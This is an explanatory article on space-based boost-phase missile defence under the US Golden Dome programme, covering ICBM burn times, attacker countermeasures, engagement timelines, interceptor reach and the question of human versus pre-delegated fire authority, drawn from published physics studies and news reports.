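# Boost-phase missile interception from space: decision time and pre-delegated fire authority

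## Boost-phase interception, space-based interceptors and fire authority

Boost-phase interception means destroying a ballistic missile while its engines are still burning. For an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry nuclear warheads more than 5,500 kilometres, that period lasts about three to five minutes. The United States is paying companies to build prototypes of weapons that would do this from orbit, as part of Golden Dome, the missile shield for the American homeland that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. To hit a missile in those few minutes, a defender has only seconds to decide whether to fire, so the question of who gives the order, and whether anyone can give it in time, is more pressing than it was for earlier missile defences.

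### The three phases of flight

In the boost phase, an ICBM's stages burn one after another and lift it out of the atmosphere. At burnout, when the last main engine stops, the missile is moving at roughly 7 kilometres a second, and it coasts from then on.

The midcourse phase follows and consists of 20 to 30 minutes of unpowered flight through space, far longer than the other phases combined. Engineers call its early part, the climb from burnout to the top of the trajectory, the ascent phase. The terminal phase begins when the warheads fall back into the atmosphere and lasts about a minute.

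Defence becomes much harder soon after burnout, when many missiles use a small manoeuvring stage, called the post-boost vehicle or "bus", to release warheads one at a time, often along with decoys. Russia's SS-18 missile can release ten warheads this way. In a vacuum, no air slows light objects more than heavy ones, so a balloon and a warhead can coast side by side for twenty minutes while the defender tries to tell them apart.

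Before burnout, the missile is one large target with a very bright flame, and a single hit stops every warhead on board from reaching its target. Stein, Lewis and Lair write in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (an American think tank), that after burnout the infrared signature an interceptor would home on disappears and the bus can scatter warheads and decoys. They also warn that an early hit may break the booster without destroying the warhead, which could then land short of its target, possibly in a third country.

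### Why the interceptors have to be in orbit

During the boost phase, a missile is still over or close to the country that launched it. An interceptor fired from the ground, a ship or an aircraft has to start near that country, and Russia and China keep many of their missiles far inland. Several schemes for shooting from nearby could work against small coastal countries, but none would cover a silo field in the middle of a continent. Satellites, by contrast, pass over every country, and no government can refuse them passage.

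Space-based interceptors also keep moving over the ground. Stein and colleagues think the most feasible kind is one that gains 4 kilometres a second from its own rocket. Such an interceptor can cover about 600 kilometres if it has 150 seconds between firing and impact. A satellite in low orbit travels at nearly 8 kilometres a second, so it crosses a circle of that radius in a little over two and a half minutes. When it comes round again about an hour and a half later, the Earth has turned beneath it by about 1,900 kilometres at the latitude of North Korea.

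At any moment, nearly all the interceptors in orbit are out of range of any given missile launch. The absentee ratio is the number that must be in orbit for each one in range. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, is quoted in *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) as saying that "the Earth moves" and that covering any place on it takes "thousands and thousands of interceptors". Stein and colleagues calculate that a constellation would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the missile and the interceptor.

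### The parts of a space-based interceptor

A space-based interceptor (SBI) has three main parts. The carrier satellite keeps the weapon in orbit, supplies it with power and receives commands. A rocket pushes the interceptor away from the satellite towards a predicted meeting point with the missile, and the speed it adds is called the fly-out velocity. The kill vehicle, at the tip, carries its own sensor and small thrusters and steers itself into the missile. It needs no explosive because it hits at a closing speed of several kilometres a second.

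An engagement runs roughly as follows:

1. Infrared sensors on satellites pick up the hot exhaust, once the missile has climbed clear of any thick cloud.
2. Computers join successive sightings into a track and judge what kind of rocket it is and where it is heading.
3. When the track is good enough to aim at a point ahead of the missile, the defender has a firing solution. The system picks an interceptor within range.
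4. The interceptor's rocket fires, and the kill vehicle makes the last corrections.

Stein and colleagues use "release time" for the time between the missile's launch and the start of the interceptor's burn. Any human decision has to fit within it, along with detection, tracking and sending the order. Each second of release time leaves the interceptor one second less to fly.

Space-based boost-phase interception is an old idea. The US Air Force began the BAMBI (Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept) programme in 1961, and in the 1980s President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative led to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small satellites that each carried a kill vehicle and its own sensors, so they would not need a separate layer of satellites to detect launches. The United States dropped these plans because of technical and political difficulties and the high cost of launching so many satellites.

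### In the loop, on the loop, automatic

People who study automated weapons sort them by the part that a person plays at the moment of firing.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With automatic fire, also called "human out of the loop", the system fires when its conditions are met and nobody can intervene. If the person is slow, confused or out of contact, a system with a human in the loop does not launch an interceptor, while a system with a human on the loop does.

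Over a longer engagement that difference can stay small, because the person usually has time to answer. In the boost phase it can determine whether the interceptor is fired. A supervisor with ten seconds must notice the alert, understand it and object in that time. After that the interceptor is on its way, and calling it off depends on a working radio link. Stein and colleagues point out that a release time of 15 seconds leaves "functionally no decision time".

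Under pre-delegated fire authority, a president or senior commander can agree long before any launch that a lower commander, or a machine, may fire when stated conditions hold. This is separate from whether a human is in the loop. An officer who presses the button under delegated authority is a human in the loop, even if the president first hears of the missile after the engagement. Official references to "human control" can mean either that a human is in the loop or that a senior leader controls the authority to fire, and the two give very different assurances.

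General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who is in charge of Golden Dome, wants operators to be able to choose the degree of automation, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*.

### What exists as of December 2026

Trump signed the executive order on 27 January 2025. It says the shield must include "at minimum", among other things, "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept". "Proliferated" means using many small satellites instead of a few large ones. The order covers attacks by major powers as well as small ones. This was a significant change from earlier US policy, which concentrated on a fairly small attack from a country such as North Korea or Iran, according to science-policy news from the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

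The Space Force then turned to a prize competition. Between late 2025 and early 2026 it signed prototype agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion in total, and it announced them in April 2026. The companies include large contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, as well as SpaceX, Anduril and start-ups such as True Anomaly. The interceptors are meant to work against missiles in both the boost phase and midcourse, and against gliding hypersonic weapons.

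Competitors must pass four tests, which the programme calls gates. Guetlein described them on 11 August, Defense Daily reported. Gate One covers design and component testing. A company must build something that can go into space at Gate Two, show that it works in space at Gate Three, and show that it works as part of the wider Golden Dome system at Gate Four. The Pentagon will decide whether to buy a constellation only after that. Guetlein regards the physics as settled and says the decision will depend on whether the interceptors are affordable and whether industry can make them in quantity.

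When Gate One closed in August 2026, Guetlein said that all the companies looked set to continue, but that he had not yet seen the results. On 30 November Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had cut five firms from parts of the contest for weak performance at the first milestone (Reuters, carried by CNA as *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). The Pentagon reportedly cut SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the group writing the software to control the armed satellites, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from the group working on firing an interceptor from a spacecraft. SpaceX remains in the hardware contest. Neither the companies nor the Pentagon had answered Reuters when it published.

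For Gate Two, the remaining teams must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, in flight tests that start in 2027. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), again drawing on Bloomberg, reports a prize of $126 million for each team that succeeds, with another $40 million for the first. Tingley's *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* quotes a colonel's promise that the Space Force will "demonstrate an initial capability in 2028". A working boost-phase shield would come after that demonstration, since the decision on production comes later and a constellation would take years to build and launch.

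A Reuters report in The Korea Times cites three people familiar with the matter, who said that a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth in late October 2026. It would be the first publicly known attempt of its kind. Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit, where the missile came from or where it ended up. It describes the attempt only as "mid-flight", so the test may not have involved the boost phase. China's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters.

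### Money and schedule

Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in a July 2025 budget law, including $5.6 billion for space-based and boost-phase interceptors. That is enough to cover the whole prize competition, but funding after the competition is much less secure.

For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $398 million through the ordinary budget and another $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. The House bill includes the $398 million but not the $17.1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *fy27 defense bill summary*. Senate appropriators would add $9.4 billion and want an independent cost estimate within 90 days, DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports. By 3 December the reconciliation bill seemed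 to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*.

Officials have given different accounts of how much this matters. In mid-November the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said she was "not concerned" about the stopgap law funding the government, because her office had already committed all its 2026 money to contracts. A week later the White House asked Congress to include $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next stopgap law. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) quotes the request's warning that without the money the programme would be "unable to continue production". The current law runs out on 11 December, and at the start of the month Congress had not agreed on a replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

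The cost of the full system is also in dispute. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a shield that does everything the executive order calls for. Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest* puts the expected cost of the interceptor network alone at more than $700 billion. Guetlein says outsiders do not know the architecture, and the budget office's director for national security analysis says the Pentagon has refused to brief the office on it.

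### What the first stage is for

Part of the gap between those figures comes from a difference in aims. On 17 September 2026, Guetlein said that the first stage, due by 2028, would "deter a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* describes a decapitation strike as a surprise attack that aims to kill a country's leaders or cut them off before they can order a response. The first stage would mostly connect weapons and sensors that the armed forces already own. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet. Guetlein has not made clear publicly how many space-based interceptors, if any, the first stage would include.

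Most physics studies of boost-phase defence model a small attack, usually a few missiles from North Korea, so their timelines suit the programme's limited first stage far better than the order's full aim of stopping Russia or China. They fit the decapitation case less well, because Guetlein has not said whose missiles he has in mind. A decapitation attack would target the people who would otherwise approve a shot, which strengthens the case for giving permission in advance, but advance permission would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

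## How long an ICBM's engines burn, and how an attacker can shorten it

The United States can choose its sensors and the speed of its interceptors, but the attacker decides how long its missiles' engines burn and can shorten the burn in the next model. So far, the choice of propellant has made the largest difference to burn time. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) puts the boost phase at four to five minutes for liquid-propellant ICBMs and three minutes for solid-propellant ones.

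### Why solid-propellant missiles burn out sooner

A liquid-propellant missile carries fuel and oxidiser in separate tanks, and its engine can burn them only as fast as the pumps deliver them. A solid-propellant missile has no pumps. Each stage is a casing packed with propellant that already contains its oxidiser. Once lit, the propellant burns over a large inner surface, so the motor produces a lot of thrust for its size and burns out quickly.

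The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) models two North Korean missiles, the liquid-propellant Hwasong-15 and the solid-propellant Hwasong-18. The figures in its companion note, *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025), imply that the Hwasong-18's thrust at lift-off is nearly three times its weight, while the Hwasong-15's is about one and a half times its weight. The Hwasong-15 therefore uses about two thirds of its thrust to hold itself up, which leaves only a third to accelerate it.

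Staging also affects burn time, because dropping an empty stage leaves the next engine less dead weight to push. The Hwasong-15 has two stages, which burn for about 128 and 161 seconds. The model of the Hwasong-18 has three, which burn for 65, 65 and 40 seconds.

Engineers cannot shorten the burn indefinitely, because the missile still has to reach about the same final speed. Reaching 7 kilometres a second in 289 seconds requires an average acceleration of about two and a half times gravity, and reaching it in 170 seconds requires a little over four times gravity. The real loads are higher, because the missile also has to climb against gravity and air resistance, and because it gets lighter as the propellant burns while the thrust stays roughly constant. The casing, guidance unit and warhead must all survive the peak load. A missile that gains speed early also flies faster through thick air,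 where drag and heating are worst.

Crews can move and hide solid-propellant missiles more easily than liquid-fuelled ones, and can launch them without fuelling them first. A country that chooses solid propellant for these reasons also gets a shorter burn, even if it isn't trying to evade missile defences.

### Published burn times

The physicists' first study of the subject, summarised in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004), came out in 2003. North Korea had no ICBM then, so the study group had to model hypothetical missiles, and it gave the liquid-propellant one a maximum burn time of 240 seconds. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, used the same figure in 2012. The table compares these models with published figures for real missiles. It leaves out American missiles because American interceptors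 would not need to stop them.

| Missile | Country | Propellant | Burn time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-17 | North Korea | Liquid | about 400 s | Analysts' models from photographs, cited by the American Physical Society |
| Hwasong-15 | North Korea | Liquid | 289 s | US officials, speaking to a journalist in 2017 |
| SS-18 | Russia | Liquid | 245–264 s | Calculation by Stein and colleagues from a space launcher that uses the same two stages |
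| Sarmat | Russia | Liquid | unknown | Stein and colleagues assume 245 s, as for the SS-18 |
| Liquid model of 2003 and 2012 | invented | Liquid | 240 s | Kleppner and colleagues |
| DF-31 type | China | Solid | about 190 s | Assumption by Stein and colleagues |
| Topol (SS-25) | Russia | Solid | 186 s | Russian handbook for the START-1 space launcher, a converted Topol |
| Hwasong-18 | North Korea | Solid | about 170 s | American Physical Society |
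| Two solid models of 2003 | invented | Solid | 170 s | Kleppner and colleagues |

The Topol's figure is among the best documented of these, but it includes only the time when a motor is burning. According to the handbook, the launcher coasts for 10 to 20 seconds between stages, and in flights to orbit its third stage separates 211 seconds after launch. If the missile coasts in the same way, a defender would have up to 25 seconds more than the table shows.

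The Hwasong-18's burn time is less certain than it looks. The study group wrote that the missile's full burn time is thought to be only about 170 seconds, but it based its model on one of the hypothetical solid-propellant missiles from the 2003 study, which also burned for 170 seconds. The two rows agree partly for that reason. The group does say that its model's performance fits what is publicly known about the missile.

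The burn time for China's DF-31-type missiles is the least well supported of these figures. Stein and colleagues have not seen footage of a full burn, so they used 190 seconds, which is about how long solid-propellant missiles generally burn. The figure matters because the Pentagon expects most of the new silos in northern China to hold missiles of this type.

Since 2012, North Korea has introduced missiles with both longer and shorter burn times. The Hwasong-15 burns about 20 per cent longer than the hypothetical liquid-fuel missile, which makes it a little easier to hit, and the huge Hwasong-17 seems to burn for longer still. The Hwasong-18's burn time, however, matches that of the hypothetical solid-fuel missiles. The study group expects North Korea to keep all three, so a defence designed around the longer-burning missiles would miss the Hwasong-18.

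### Why the useful window closes before burnout

The warhead can survive a hit on its missile, and Kleppner and colleagues think it usually would. The interceptor therefore has to hit the missile before the warhead is moving fast enough to reach a place the defender wants to protect.

How far a warhead coasts depends very steeply on its speed. For a round Earth without air, the greatest distance it can reach follows from a textbook formula:

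sin(θ/2) = q / (2 − q)

Here θ is the angle between the launch point and the target, measured at the centre of the Earth (one degree is about 111 kilometres on the ground). The quantity q is the square of the warhead's speed divided by the square of orbital speed near the ground, which is about 7.9 kilometres a second. A warhead moving at 7.1 kilometres a second can travel about 9,400 kilometres, and an extra 100 metres a second adds about 600 kilometres to that range.

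The study group's model of the Hwasong-15 gains that 100 metres a second in less than two seconds near the end of its burn. If its thrust ends ten seconds early, the formula gives a maximum range of between 8,000 and 9,000 kilometres instead of 13,000. This estimate is rough because the formula ignores the height at which the engine stops, but it explains why a missile needs to burn only a few seconds longer to reach Los Angeles than to reach Alaska. *Boost-Phase Intercept Systems for National Missile Defense* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), the full version of the 2003 study, plots each model missile's range against how many seconds early its thrust ends.

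Alaska is the part of the United States closest to North Korea along these flight paths. A warhead needs less speed to get there, so the deadline for protecting it comes first. The American Physical Society gives these latest useful moments of impact, in seconds after launch:

| Area the defence protects | Hwasong-15 (burns 289 s) | Hwasong-18 (burns about 170 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland United States, except northern cities | 285 s | 165 s |
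| Northern cities as well | 275 s | 155 s |
| Alaska as well | 260 s | 145 s |

"Northern cities" means those in the northern parts of the East Coast, the West Coast and the Midwest. The trajectories in the top row have the longest burns and suit the defender best. The study group used them for its main estimates of how many interceptors a constellation needs.

Adding Alaska to the defended area uses up 25 seconds of the available time against the Hwasong-15 and 20 seconds against the Hwasong-18. That is nearly as much as the 30 seconds the study group sets aside for a human decision in the versions of its calculations that include one.

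The defender also cannot pick the row that matches the target, because it does not know the target. If a Hwasong-15 heading for Los Angeles is hit after 260 seconds, its warhead could still come down in the Aleutian Islands. The defender could wait until 285 seconds and still protect Los Angeles, but it would be accepting the risk that a live warhead lands in Alaska.

The study group gives different deadlines for hitting the Hwasong-18 in different parts of its report. For interceptors on ships and drones, the deadline is 145 seconds to protect Boston, and an earlier hit would protect Alaska too. For interceptors in orbit, it is 155 seconds for northern cities and 145 for Alaska. The ship and drone figures are based on *Drone-based, Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean ICBMs* (Wells, Priedhorsky and colleagues, 2024), which uses flights computed from one launch site near the Chinese border,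 and this may explain the difference. The deadlines are precise to roughly ten seconds either way.

The 2003 study group found the same pattern with its slower-built but shorter-burning liquid missile. To protect Alaska, the interceptor had to hit no later than 227 seconds after launch, 13 seconds before burnout, and the warhead might then strike Russia. In most of its timelines, the group set the deadline at five seconds before burnout. Kleppner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the defence look better than it would be. A defender could work out the true deadline only by knowing the missile's exact capabilities and programmed path, and it will never know either in advance. The group ignored that uncertainty, but a commander who took it into account would aim to hit earlier.

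### Fast-burn boosters

All these deadlines assume missiles that burn for about three minutes or more. During the Strategic Defense Initiative, scientists argued over how much an attacker could shorten the burn.

Stein and colleagues trace the main estimates. The Fletcher Panel, an early commission on the initiative, reportedly received a paper saying that a solid-propellant ICBM could burn out in 60 seconds while losing less than 20 per cent of its payload. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued in *Nature* that a constellation of Brilliant Pebbles could pay for itself against the Soviet SS-18. They assumed about 600 seconds between the SS-18's launch and the release of its last warhead. Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-standing critic of missile defence, replied in the same journal that the Soviet Union already had faster-burning missiles and could build a single-warhead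 solid-propellant missile that burned for 100 seconds and weighed only 5 per cent more.

Much of that dispute was about whether to count only the time the SS-18's main engines burn or also the time its post-boost vehicle takes to release its ten warheads. The main engines stop after about 245 to 264 seconds. The 600-second figure includes the release of the warheads, and an interceptor that arrives at second 595 is too late to stop nine of the ten.

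Garwin's estimate and the Fletcher Panel's cannot be combined into one curve, because he gave the penalty for a shorter burn in missile weight and the panel's paper gave it in payload. Both were calculations on paper. The accelerations they imply are demanding but not absurd. A 100-second burn requires an average of about seven times gravity, and a 60-second burn about twelve. The interceptors in the American Physical Society's calculations average ten, though they carry far less.

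Nobody has published evidence of a missile in service that burns out in 100 seconds. The closest is Russia's Topol-M, the successor to the Topol. Stein and colleagues cite reporting that its designers gave it a much faster burn than the Topol to complicate defences, but they give no figure in seconds. To show how much depends on burn time, they calculate what a defence against a North Korean garrison would need using a 100-second missile, though they say North Korea may not be able to build such a missile now.

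In the 1980s, Soviet academicians publicly discussed ways to counter Reagan's programme, including shorter burn times, more missiles and attacks on the satellites. Chinese diplomats and military specialists reportedly said later that China would respond in the same way.

An interceptor in orbit could barely reach a missile that burns for 100 seconds. If the defender fires 45 seconds after launch, the earliest time the physicists allow against solid-propellant missiles, and must hit five seconds before burnout, the interceptor has 50 seconds to fly. At an average acceleration of ten times gravity, it needs about 40 seconds to reach its full speed of 4 kilometres a second. Against a missile that burns for 60 seconds, it would have only ten seconds to fly. A faster-burning missile would climb above the clouds sooner, which might give the defender a few more seconds, but too few to change the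 result. Stein and colleagues assume in their model that the interceptor reaches full speed at once, which they acknowledge favours the defender, especially against missiles with short burns.

A missile that burns faster can also finish its burn at a lower altitude. According to Kleppner and colleagues, air pressure and heat prevent kill vehicles from opening their sensor windows below about 70 kilometres. The more of its burn a missile completes below that height, the less time the kill vehicle has to see it.

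### Dog-legs, evasive upper stages and early release

The attacker can also reduce the defender's time in other ways, some of which need no new engine. To avoid arguments about feasibility, the American Physical Society's 2003 study considered only countermeasures that some country had already deployed on operational missiles and that North Korea could probably copy. Three of its five examples affect the missile's powered flight. The upper stages can fly evasive manoeuvres, they can release rocket-propelled decoys and jammers, and the missile can release its warhead while the last stage is still burning. The other two, launching many missiles at once and launching decoy rockets, overload or confuse the defence. The study does not say which missiles used which countermeasure.

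The list omits fast-burn boosters and, at least under that name, dog-legs, in which the missile starts in one direction and then turns to another. Kleppner and colleagues treat this as one of the ordinary ways to fly an ICBM. In their examples, a solid-propellant missile follows its longest-range path for 110 seconds and then pitches up or down by about 20 degrees, or turns sideways out of its original plane. It can also fly a steeper, lofted path from the start. In all the cases they drew, the missile kept at least 88 per cent of its maximum range.

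The missile gives up little by turning, but the turn makes interception much harder because the interceptor left its satellite long before. The study group estimated that the defence would have to be ready for an intercept anywhere in a volume more than 100 kilometres on each side, at a time uncertain by up to 70 seconds. The kill vehicle has to make up the difference with its own fuel. The group concluded that it would need to respond to a change of course within a tenth of a second, accelerate at 15 times gravity in the last few seconds, and be able to change its velocity by at least 2 kilometres a second in total. Carrying the fuel for that makes the kill vehicle heavier, so it needs a bigger rocket to reach the same speed.

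The possibility of a dog-leg, or mid-flight turn, also forces the defender to intercept earlier. A missile could set off towards the north-eastern United States and then turn to strike Alaska, giving up range for a better chance of getting past the defence. To be sure of stopping a Hwasong-15, the defender must therefore hit it by 260 seconds, even when it appears to be heading for Boston. This gives the defender 15 seconds less, whether or not the missile turns.

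Evasive upper stages weave late in the burn, when the kill vehicle is closing in. Small random changes in thrust already push a missile slightly off its predicted path, and weaving adds to the deviation. An interceptor is most vulnerable to these deviations while it coasts between its booster's burnout and the start of the kill vehicle's motor, because it cannot correct its course then. The American Physical Society therefore preferred interceptors with a 50-second burn for its drone calculations. A 25-second burn would have added only about 15 kilometres of reach and lengthened the coast.

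An attacker can also release the warhead while the last stage is still burning. The warhead must already have the speed to reach its target, so in principle the deadline for interception does not change. But the stage keeps burning just as brightly, and an interceptor that homes on the flame will hit a rocket that no longer carries the warhead. The defender can no longer use burnout to tell when its time runs out, and the release is hard to detect from a distance. A missile with range to spare can release its warhead earlier than one that needs every second of thrust.

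Russia has tested a related arrangement, in which each warhead has its own small post-boost vehicle instead of sharing one. A hit after separation would then stop one warhead at most, so according to Stein and colleagues, the useful time for interception ends when the third stage burns out. They say Russia tried this in 2017 on a Topol-M, but the article they cite, by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is about a different missile, the Yars. Some analysts think China's DF-61, recently shown in a parade, uses the same arrangement, but they infer this from how China names its missiles. In either case, the extra hardware would reduce the payload.

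An attacker can also fire on a depressed trajectory, a flatter path that keeps the missile in the atmosphere for longer, but this considerably reduces its range and exposes it to more stress and heat. Dimming the exhaust flame is less promising. Stein and colleagues point out that American warning satellites were tracking aircraft on afterburner in the 1980s, so hiding an ICBM's much larger flame may not be worth the effort.

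### What defenders of the idea reply

Supporters of boost-phase defence accept that attackers will respond, but argue that every defence faces countermeasures and that those in the boost phase are less of a problem than those later in flight. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, make this case and add that even well-known critics of current American missile defences have favoured boost-phase interception in some form. Garwin, for example, argued against Brilliant Pebbles in 1990 but proposed interceptors on drones near North Korea in 2018.

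The American Physical Society's study group agrees that some tricks proposed against midcourse defence, such as balloons that look like warheads, would not work against a boosting missile. But it disagrees about how much this helps the defence, because operational missiles have already used some of the other countermeasures.

The other reply is that better technology could speed up the defense. Defense News' *As missile threats grow, don't give up on boost-phase defense* (2022) concedes that the time is very short but argues that advances in several fields could make earlier intercepts possible. Canavan wrote in 2003 that new satellites would let a defender fire 30 seconds after launch. The study group itself acknowledges that better sensors and machine learning might let the engagement start sooner, though nobody has measured by how much. The physicists assume that the defender fires at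 45 seconds against a solid-propellant missile, so perfect sensors and instant decisions could save at most 45 seconds, while shortening the burn from 170 seconds to 100 takes away 70.

Faster interceptors would help, but they would make the satellites much heavier. By Stein and colleagues' figures, doubling the speed an interceptor gains from its rocket, from 4 to 8 kilometres a second, raises each satellite's mass from 715 to about 5,400 kilograms.

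The strongest point in the defenders' favour may be that attackers have been slow to use their options for shortening the burn. Russia is replacing the SS-18 with the Sarmat, another heavy liquid-propellant missile, which had its second successful test in May 2026. A country that wants to carry ten warheads on one rocket has good reasons to accept a long burn, and giving up that payload would be a real loss. But Russia has had no boost-phase defence to worry about, so its choices so far are weak evidence of what it would build if the United States started to deploy one.

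North Korea is a better guide to how fast burn times can change. In December 2022, after several years of work on large solid motors, it announced a successful ground test of one. It flew the Hwasong-18 in April, July and December 2023, and seems to have treated the missile as deployed since the December flight, about a year after the announcement. The Hwasong-18 burns for well under half as long as the Hwasong-17, which first flew successfully in 2022. The study group thinks that a constellation of interceptors would take a decade or more to design and build, and about as long again to improve significantly. The constellation's planners would therefore have to guess at the start how long the missiles of the late 2030s will burn.

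## The engagement clock from launch to impact

The missile's burn time sets the defender's deadline. The defender's clock starts well after launch, because cloud can hide the missile for its first half-minute or more, and working out where it is going takes longer still. The American Physical Society's study group has calculated how much time that leaves against North Korea's liquid-propellant Hwasong-15 and solid-propellant Hwasong-18.

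### Waiting for the missile to clear the clouds

On a clear day, a sensitive infrared telescope in orbit could see a missile's flame as soon as its engines light. Kleppner and colleagues considered a hypothetical system built from the best laboratory sensors of 2003, which could see down to the ground and scan the scene once a second. Even that system could not detect a rocket beneath dense cloud. Such cloud is fairly rare above 7 kilometres at middle latitudes, so they assumed the system would first detect a missile at that height.

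The American Physical Society allows 45 seconds for a Hwasong-15 to climb above any clouds and be detected, and 30 seconds for a Hwasong-18. The Hwasong-15 takes longer because it lifts off with much less thrust for its weight. The defender can't count on a clear sky because the attacker chooses when to launch.

The American warning satellites of 2003, the Defense Support Program, would have done much worse. To reduce false signals, their telescopes used wavelengths at which a rocket's exhaust is invisible below 10 kilometres, and they took readings only every 10 seconds. The Hwasong-15 would need roughly 55 seconds to climb that high, so the satellites would have had one or at best two readings of it by the time a modern system could fire.

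At the first sighting, the defender knows only the position of a bright spot, which could be a rocket, a jet aircraft or a large fire on the ground. If it is a rocket, the defender still doesn't know when it took off, because cloud hid the launch. A missile 7 kilometres up may have been flying for 30 seconds or 45.

### From a bright spot to a firing solution

According to Kleppner and colleagues, a defender identifies a missile by its high horizontal speed, which takes time to develop because an ICBM climbs almost straight up at first. At one scan a second, the defender collects about 20 readings of the liquid-propellant Hwasong-15 before it has a firing solution, about 65 seconds after launch. For the solid-propellant Hwasong-18, it collects about 15 readings and has a solution at about 45 seconds. In its companion note, the American Physical Society describes these as the earliest possible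 times to commit an interceptor, based on detailed simulations in the 2003 study. Those simulations left out delays in processing and transmitting data, so a real system with the same sensors would fire later.

At this point the defender knows only that a large rocket is in flight and roughly which way it is heading. By 65 seconds the Hwasong-15 has gained less than a tenth of its final speed, so most of the steering that decides where the warhead lands is still to come. Flight paths from North Korea to the 48 contiguous states span about 40 degrees, and the interceptor would typically meet the missile 400 to 500 kilometres from the launch site. If the defender knew only that the rocket was somewhere within those 40 degrees, the possible meeting points would be spread over about 300 kilometres.

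The rate of climb is a strong clue to the propellant, but it does not show when the last stage will stop burning or whether the rocket is a weapon. Barton and colleagues write that in many cases a defence could not tell a peaceful space launch from an ICBM attack. It would have to shoot at every rocket that nobody had cleared beforehand.

In 2012 the National Research Council found it counterproductive to commit an interceptor before a firing solution was available, according to the American Physical Society. Firing earlier on a worse track gains time, but the interceptor then has to correct its course in flight, and a rough calculation suggests this could use up its capacity to manoeuvre. If the interceptor sets off towards a point that turns out to be 150 kilometres wrong, and the correction starts with 100 seconds left, the kill vehicle has to add 1.5 kilometres a second of sideways speed.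 The society's design for a space-based kill vehicle can change its velocity by 2.5 kilometres a second in total, and it needs some of that for the final chase. With 60 seconds left, the correction would use all of it.

### Decision time

The study group uses "decision time" to mean any time the defender spends before firing once it has a first estimate of the trajectory. The defender can use this time to check whether the object is an ICBM, another kind of missile or a decoy launch meant to draw fire. It can also resolve doubts about how well its own system is working at that moment and better estimate the missile's type, performance and path. Barton and colleagues also count the time that parts of the system need to communicate with each other.

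These definitions don't require a person to be involved. Computers could use all of that time to collect more readings, and the companion note justifies a pause of about 30 seconds partly by arguing that better information makes a hit more likely. Even a fully automatic defence might therefore wait. An officer who has to approve the shot would have only the part of those 30 seconds not used by the computers and radio links.

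Victoria Samson, quoted in Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, says that in these few minutes somebody or something must identify a launch, recognise it as a threat and decide to intercept it. The physicists' 45 or 65 seconds cover the first task and only part of the second.

The defender would learn more from waiting an extra 30 seconds against the Hwasong-18 than against the Hwasong-15. For the Hwasong-18, the wait would run from 45 to 75 seconds after launch. In the study group's model, the first stage burns out at 65 seconds, so the defender would see one motor stop and the next one start, which should help to identify the missile. For the Hwasong-15, the wait would run from 65 to 95 seconds, but the first stage burns until 128 seconds, so the defender would get 30 more readings of the same engine.

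In neither case would the pause be long enough to determine the missile's target for certain. The mid-flight turns that Kleppner and colleagues drew for a solid-propellant missile began 110 seconds after its launch, when the interceptor would already be in flight.

### How far an interceptor can fly

Once the interceptor fires, its reach depends on its speed, its acceleration and the time left. The distance can be worked out in two parts. If the rocket accelerates steadily at a until it reaches its full speed v, the burn lasts v/a seconds. The average speed during the burn is half of v, so the interceptor covers v²/2a. It then coasts at full speed for the rest of the flight time t and covers v × (t − v/a). Adding the two gives:

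reach = v × (t − v/2a)

At the study group's speed of 4 kilometres a second and acceleration of ten times gravity, the interceptor's burn lasts 41 seconds and covers about 80 kilometres. The term v/2a is 20 seconds, so the interceptor gets as far as one that left 20 seconds later and flew at full speed all the way.

The distance an interceptor must cover is measured from where its carrier satellite will be at impact, because the interceptor keeps the satellite's orbital speed and adds its own. A satellite in low orbit travels about 1,700 kilometres in 220 seconds, so the interceptor best placed to hit a missile may still be far beyond the horizon when it fires.

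The table applies the formula to the study group's firing times and deadlines.

| Missile and latest useful impact | Flight time with no decision time | Reach | Flight time with 30 s of decision time | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, 285 s (mainland except northern cities) | 220 s | 800 km | 190 s | 680 km |
| Hwasong-15, 260 s (Alaska as well) | 195 s | 700 km | 165 s | 580 km |
| Hwasong-18, 165 s (mainland except northern cities) | 120 s | 400 km | 90 s | 280 km |
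| Hwasong-18, 145 s (Alaska as well) | 100 s | 320 km | 70 s | 200 km |

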